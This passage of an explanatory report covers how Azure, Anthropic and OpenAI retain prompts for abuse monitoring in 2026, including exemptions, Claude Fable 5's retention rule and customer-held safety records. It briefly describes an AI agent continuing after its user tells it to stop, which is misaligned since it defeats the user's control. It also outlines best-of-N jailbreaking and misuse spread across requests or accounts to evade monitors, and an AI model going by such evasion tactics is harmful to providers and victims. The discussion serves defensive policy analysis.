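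Stored prompts can help clear that customer. When Microsoft discovered the thefts, it was still keeping all prompts from default customers for up to 30 days, so an investigator could have compared a company's normal requests with the thief's. An exempt customer would need its own logs to show that the requests came from someone else.

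## Stricter terms for the most capable models, 2026

A customer approved for modified abuse monitoring may not get it for every model. On its Limited Access page as of June 2026, Microsoft offered the exemption to customers and partners that had an account team or belonged to an "eligible program", subject to additional requirements. It also warned that "some advanced" models might have "more stringent criteria for turning off abuse monitoring", but did not name the models or the criteria.

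Microsoft also did not say whether an existing approval carries over to a new model. Approval applies to a subscription, and the ContentLogging entry describes a resource, which can hold several models. It is unclear how a customer could tell that Microsoft had kept monitoring on for only one of them.

Microsoft added the warning to its abuse monitoring page between July 2025 and 9 April 2026. It may have done so on 3 October 2025, when it revised the related privacy page, but the change log for that page doesn't mention stricter criteria. The warning is older than the models that led to a public dispute over retention in the summer of 2026.

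### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's two big releases of that summer are obvious candidates for stricter terms. Microsoft made the GPT-5.6 models generally available in July 2026. Its launch post covers prices, regions and tools for building agents but does not mention abuse monitoring or the exemption. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the most capable GPT-5.6 model, *gpt-5.6-sol*, advertises it for finding software vulnerabilities and lists "account-level review mechanisms" among its protections. That phrase could simply mean the pattern monitoring that Azure already had. Microsoft does not explain who does the reviewing or whether it applies to exempt customers.

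GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, at first through Microsoft's Limited Access Program. By 14 September, Microsoft had retitled its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to say that the model was generally available. Limited Access controls who can use a model, though, so a generally available model may still have stricter rules for turning off monitoring. The announcement doesn't settle whether Astra does.

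Astra can also operate other software by interpreting what is on the screen. A hospital using it to update patient records could therefore send it far more than the text an employee types. This ability also makes the model more useful to attackers, so it strengthens the arguments both for and against monitoring. An exempt customer would be wise to get a written answer about monitoring from its account team before using a new model on confidential material.

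### Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of stricter terms on Azure came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and Microsoft offered it through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, but has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

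Anthropic classed both models as needing additional safeguards. Under the June version of its *Covered Models*, the company would keep all prompts and completions for at least 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Customers could not use them with zero data retention, in which the provider keeps no copy after answering a request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that even customers who had already negotiated such an agreement lost it for these models.

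Flagged material could be kept much longer. Hale (2026) gave a limit of two years in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. *Zero Data Retention for Copilot and Azure OpenAI*, a guide by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy in Anthropic's partner network, adds that Anthropic may keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

The day after the release, The Verge's Tom Warren, in *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, reported from unnamed sources that Microsoft, which was selling the model, was limiting its own employees' use of it while its lawyers evaluated the retention terms. The concerns centred on customer data and confidential information, according to Reuters. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees*, described the restriction as a temporary ban.

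Microsoft's restriction suggests that the worries of law firms and hospitals were reasonable. Microsoft had far more lawyers and security staff than any of them, and it still wanted to study the contract before letting another provider hold its confidential text. Its lawyers had not concluded that the terms were unacceptable. Microsoft had itself been storing Azure customers' prompts for up to 30 days, but approved customers could opt out, while nobody could for Fable 5, which weakens any charge of hypocrisy.

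Anthropic withdrew both models on the evening of 12 June after a US export-control order that, according to the law firm Steptoe, restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone rather than try to separate users by nationality. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the 30-day rule still in force, according to Lutkus (2026) in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

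It is unclear whether Microsoft ever lifted its internal restriction. In September, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) mentioned the restriction as one result of Anthropic's policy but did not report whether it was still in place.

### Whose terms apply to Claude on Azure

An Azure exemption would not have applied to Fable 5, because Claude is not one of the Models sold by Azure. In April 2026 Microsoft told customers that they agree to Anthropic's terms when they buy Claude through Foundry, and that Anthropic processes the data. Microsoft wrote in a separate announcement that the processing takes place in Azure but that Anthropic operates it. Prompts can therefore stay in Microsoft's data centres without being covered by its abuse monitoring rules.

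Customers can easily miss this because they use the same login and Azure controls for both kinds of model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and question site, the Foundry documentation did not clearly state how long Anthropic keeps data.

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company sets retention separately for each Azure subscription, and a customer with zero data retention had to create another subscription to use the covered models. A hospital can therefore let a research team try Fable 5 in the new subscription while keeping patient records in the old one, provided that its administrators control who can use each.

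The arrangement is different in Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, where Anthropic has supplied most Claude models since January 2026 as Microsoft's subcontractor, under Microsoft's data terms. But IntuitionLabs reports that Microsoft put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a separate group, "Preview models with Data Retention", to which Anthropic's terms apply. Microsoft turned this group off by default for every organisation, so an administrator has to choose to accept the retention.

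### The case for keeping records

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Other examples are espionage by governments and data extortion campaigns. Anthropic's later *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added that thieves had used stolen business credentials, and that the most sophisticated misuse could be spread over several sessions and accounts.

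Suppose someone plans to steal a company's files and demand money for them. Over two weeks, they ask a model how to list the file servers on a network, then for a script that compresses folders, then for help with a firm letter to an executive. A network administrator might send the first two requests and a lawyer the third, so anyone who can't see all three together has little reason to worry.

The argument is stronger for some of Anthropic's examples than for others. A provider could catch best-of-N jailbreaking without storing text, by counting how often a classifier detects an attempt. Counting does little against the extortionist, because none of the requests would get a bad score. Stored text also lets investigators who learn of a new attack method search the past month for other people who used it. They can't do that with scores from a classifier that wasn't designed to detect it.

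Anthropic wrote that it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse", but it did not say how many attacks it had found only because it stored the text. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much the rule improves safety, even if they accept the reasoning.

Software can instead review each prompt as it arrives, as Microsoft does for exempt customers. This works better than a stored log when a request is clearly dangerous on its own, such as one for working malware, because the provider can block the answer before anyone uses it. But it does little about the extortionist unless the software keeps some information from earlier requests.

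OpenAI opposed Anthropic's solution but agreed with it about the problem. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it checked zero-retention customers' interactions one at a time, and that some serious risks might be visible only across several. These included risks from agents. For example, a model working on a long task might continue after its user has told it to stop.

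### Breaches and duties of confidence

Storing confidential prompts creates a risk that someone will steal them or a careless employee will expose them. Anthropic tried to limit this risk in its June terms. By default, none of its staff could read stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled procedure, for example after the software had flagged it. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible customers can also get audit logs and use their own encryption keys. Microsoft puts similar limits on its reviewers.

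Many customers, however, object even when the provider's security is good. A lawyer with a duty of confidence may have no right to share a client's file, even with a provider that never loses data. Anthropic found that many regulated customers wanted their own trained and cleared staff to do any human review. These customers handle privileged legal material, drug-safety reports and non-public information, and strict rules govern who may see these. If they add a company that holds such data, they must also notify their own customers and update contracts.

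The GDPR does not generally ban letting a provider store personal data for 30 days. It requires a legal basis, a suitable contract and adequate protection, among other things. Some critics overstated the legal problem, including Willing, who wrote that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR's requirements. A promise to a client that no outside company will keep the file is often a bigger obstacle, because the provider's safeguards cannot satisfy it.

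### Records that the customer holds

Both companies then proposed keeping the records but moving them out of the provider's control. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the prompts and completions stay on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across them. When it finds one, OpenAI receives the type and severity of the alert but not the text, and may act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can share the text in an appeal.

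Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later, Anthropic changed course and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. It lets customers keep the records in their own cloud account, including on Azure. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

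This should work well for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants the thief out. It looks weaker when the customer commits the fraud, since warning a fraudster achieves little. Anthropic would then have to rely on its automated systems to act. OpenAI's version has an advantage here because OpenAI also gets an alert. Both schemes may also struggle with an attack spread over several companies' accounts, because no single store would contain all of it.

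Until its scheme was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention after all. This suggests that it did not think it needed stored records for every customer, although competition from OpenAI may also have influenced the decision.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* kept 30-day retention as the default, despite headlines about a dropped requirement. The rule also applied to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had added to the list on 9 November. Zero retention was a temporary option, mainly for customers' internal business applications. Anthropic could withdraw the option, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement still applied.

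### Terms elsewhere

Anthropic's rule also applies on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, which Anthropic also called Vertex AI in June. Customers who use the covered models there had to turn on retention too. Both clouds are also due to support the new scheme, in which customers hold the records.

OpenAI's own service has an exemption that is also called Modified Abuse Monitoring, but it is separate from Microsoft's and needs OpenAI's approval. According to OpenAI's November 2026 documentation, approved customers can choose between this and zero data retention. Both keep prompts and responses out of the monitoring logs, with a rare exception for images and files. Zero data retention also stops some features from saving conversations. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them.

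| Service | Stored by default | How a customer can avoid this | How the provider can limit the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models sold by Azure, mid-2026 | Prompts and completions, probably for up to 30 days | Modified abuse monitoring, for approved customers with an account team or in an eligible programme | Stricter criteria for some advanced models, or a request to accept human review again |
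| OpenAI's own API, November 2026 | Logs that may contain prompts and responses, usually for up to 30 days | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, with approval | Making a model ineligible for a particular customer, with written notice |
| Anthropic's covered models on any platform, November 2026 | Prompts and completions, for at least 30 days | Temporary zero data retention for eligible customers, with customer-held records to follow | Changing or withdrawing the temporary arrangement |

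OpenAI, like Microsoft, can refuse the exemption for particular models, but it is much more specific about what follows. It must first notify the affected customer in writing. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. Alternatively, it may keep and read only the text that its classifiers flag, and only to investigate or prevent severe risks. A hospital's lawyers could assess either arrangement much more easily than Microsoft's warning about "more stringent criteria."
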